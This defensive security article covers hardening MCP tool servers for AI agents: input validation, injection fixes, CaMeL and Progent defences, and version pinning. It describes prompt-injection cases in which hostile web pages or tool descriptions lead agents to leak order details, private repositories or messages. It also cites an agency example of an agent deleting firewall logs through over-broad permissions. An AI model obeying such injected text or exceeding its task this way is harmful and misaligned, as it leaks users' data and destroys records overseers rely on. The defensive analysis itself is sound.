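"query": {"type": "string", "description": "The SQL query to execute"}
```

Checking that an input is a string excludes numbers and lists, but an attacker needs only a string. That string could be a command to delete a whole table instead of a request for one row, and it can contain apostrophes, semicolons, newlines and `../`.

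A schema helps more when the permitted values leave no room for instructions. The same tool has a `region` argument, also declared as a string. The developer could replace that with a list of the regions that exist:

```
"region": {"enum": ["us-west1", "us-east1"]}
```

The server would then reject anything else. This isn't possible for the search term in `search_notes`, because people need to search for names and phrases that the developer can't list.

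The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs but doesn't define what counts as enough. Under the NSA guidance, servers should also check ranges and sizes, and consider where the program will use each value. Elsewhere, the specification deals with injection by neutralizing the input. A client that copies an argument into a web request's header must encode any value containing a newline, which could otherwise start a new header. This lets legitimate text with newlines through safely, without a list of forbidden characters.

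In mid-2026, the security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 open-source agents and found that text filters on shell commands failed in 10 of them (SC Media, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

Scanners take little effort to run, but people have to read their findings. At the precision Kraishan measured, a reviewer would read about six command-injection alarms for each real flaw. Kraishan suggests failing a build automatically only for the more reliable findings, such as dependencies with no fixed version and login tokens passed to another service. Command-injection alarms should first go to a tool that follows data through the code.

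A person can also check each call before it runs. The specification says that someone should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients should show the user the call's inputs. This check is worth doing before an agent deletes files or sends money. But if the agent asks for approval of every search, the user may start approving calls without reading them.

### Reviewing a server with three tools

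Suppose a shop builds a support assistant with three tools. `find_orders` queries the order database, `read_manual` opens product manuals, and `fetch_page` downloads a delivery company's tracking page. Strangers can write to the assistant, so the programmer should treat every tool argument as a possible attack.

| Tool | Likely weakness | Fix that removes it | Limit that contains a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
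| `find_orders` | SQL injection | A fixed query with parameters | A read-only database account that sees only the orders |
| `read_manual` | Path traversal | A list of manuals to choose from | An operating-system account that can read only the manuals |
| `fetch_page` | Server-side request forgery | A list of permitted websites | An outgoing proxy that blocks internal addresses |

**Orders.** A parameterised query prevents SQL injection, but it doesn't prevent the model from asking for another customer's orders. Customer number 18 is as valid as 17. The server should therefore take the number from the customer's login and not let the model supply it:

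```
db.execute("SELECT id, status FROM orders WHERE customer = ?",
           [login.customer])
```

Model Context Protocol guidance applies the same principle to handles, which are identifiers a server gives out for things like shopping carts. A server with logins should tie each handle to the logged-in user, so that someone who guesses another user's handle can't use it.

**Manuals.** If the manuals change too often to list, the programmer can check the final path instead. Here `MANUALS` is the full path of the folder:

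```
path = (MANUALS / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(MANUALS):
    return error
```

`resolve()` works out any double dots and follows links to other folders. `is_relative_to()` compares whole folder names, not just the opening characters.

The limit in the table is harder to achieve than it looks, because tools that run in one process share its permissions. If all three tools run that way, `read_manual` might be able to open the settings file that holds the database password. The shop can prevent this by running the tools as separate programs under separate accounts, but it would then have more programs to install and update.

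**Web pages.** The shop needs only a short list of delivery companies' websites. A general page reader has to check numerical addresses, and Model Context Protocol guidance warns against writing that check by hand because an address can be written in several ways. For example, many programs treat 2130706433 as 127.0.0.1, which a simple comparison would miss. The guidance recommends an outgoing proxy such as Smokescreen, which blocks internal destinations even if the tool's own check fails. This advice concerns the addresses that clients fetch while logging in, but the same defences suit a page-fetching tool.

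This weakness also occurs in prominent projects. A June 2026 draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, cites public reports of it in the MCP project's own collection of servers and in Microsoft's browser-control server, Playwright MCP.

The code changes for all three tools are short, so there is little point in ranking them. A priority calculation would help with the separate accounts and the proxy, which take longer to set up.

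### Misuse of legitimate permissions

A serious objection to this approach is that an attacker may not need a coding flaw. Suppose the shop lets `fetch_page` open any public website. A hostile page could cause the model to look up a customer's orders and then fetch an address on the attacker's site with the order details added to the end, even though both tools work as their developer intended.

The NSA describes a real case of this type. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave it access to all their repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which an employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write anywhere on the computer. Argument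 lists and schemas wouldn't prevent either problem.

Code repairs have the limits the objection describes, but they are still necessary. A user may allow an agent only to search notes, but if the search tool has a command injection vulnerability, that permission also lets an attacker run any program. Rules about which tools a model may call are reliable only if each tool does no more than its description suggests.

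Narrower permissions deal with much of the remaining risk. The shop's list of permitted websites would stop the order details from reaching the attacker's site. OWASP and the MCP project prohibit passing a user's login token to another service, because the tool would then act with authority meant for something else.

The Australian agency wrote its guidance with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They give the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Following it would prevent the worst outcomes but also rule out many of the tasks companies want agents for.

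### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers can train a model to ignore hostile instructions, but this leaves some risk. Narisetty's group cites Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. Some situations therefore seem much harder to attack than others, but an attacker who can keep trying still has good odds.

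CaMeL is a design that limits what hostile text can do even if it fools a model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request but never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material but can't call tools. A custom interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

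If the user asks for a comparison between an article and their notes, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
page = fetch_page(url)
topic = quarantined_model("What is the main topic?", page)
notes = search_notes(topic)
```

A hidden sentence in the article can't add a step that sends an email, because the plan existed before either model read the article. But it can affect `topic`. If the quarantined model returns `budget; date`, the original version of `search_notes` will still run `date` as a command. The policy could block any search term that came from a web page, but then the user wouldn't get the comparison. So the tool still needs to be repaired, even with CaMeL.

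Narisetty and colleagues compare the reported results on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Developers also have to rewrite their agent to use it. CaMeL's developers showed that information could still leak through side channels.

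A less disruptive design, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Developers can put it between an existing agent and its tools, so it may be the more realistic option for a company with a working agent.

The average task score doesn't show which functions users would lose. A plan written in advance works badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as in "open my latest email and do what it asks". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that most can't support such tasks and that 33 need extra computing. Some loss of function is unavoidable, because a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email says gives control to the sender. A defence that permits this has to decide which of the sender's requests are acceptable.

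The low attack rates may also be too optimistic, because researchers tested these designs mainly on existing attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to detect hostile text or train models to resist it, had mostly looked strong on such tests. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Narisetty's group tried an adapted attack on Progent with a small open model. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the adapted attack may have done worse than the ordinary ones because it was a poor attack. The researchers used a single template and say a stronger test is still needed.

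Defences that protect each agent separately can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a group in which one agent queries a database, another coordinates the work and a third sends email. Each agent has its own CaMeL defence, but the record of where text came from is lost when one agent passes the text to another. The first two agents treat a hostile instruction as data, while the email agent's privileged model treats it as part of its assignment and sends private information to the attacker.

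### Pinning versions

A review covers only the version that was reviewed. Of the registry's servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, according to Kraishan. Most of these changes were new descriptions, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different network host. At least half of the servers that changed anything made their first change on the day they were listed.

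Neither the registry nor a user's client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and installed clients receive no notice of the new host. The registry doesn't record a server's tool definitions, so the 40.6% excludes changes to the tools.

Pinning means accepting only a version that someone has approved. For a server that runs on the user's computer, the client can record the package's digest, a short value calculated from its contents, and refuse a package that doesn't match. For a remote server, the client can record the host, tool descriptions and schemas, then ask the user to approve the server again if any of them change. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends an approved list of tools and versions.

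Keeping a copy of the descriptions would help against an attack that the NSA describes. Researchers built a server that gave a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after the second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. MCP has a notification for changes to the tool list, but the server sends it, so a malicious server can omit it.

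Pinning a remote server is less reliable because its operator can change the code without changing the host or the descriptions. A company that needs to know exactly what is running has to install the server on its own machines.

A pinned version also keeps its flaws until someone updates it. Many public servers already have known flaws because nobody updates them, and strict pinning without an update schedule would make that more common. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP server with its version and patch history, and scanning the network for servers that nobody recorded. When an advisory appears, the company can check the inventory for the affected version, compare the new release with the old one, and then pin the new one.
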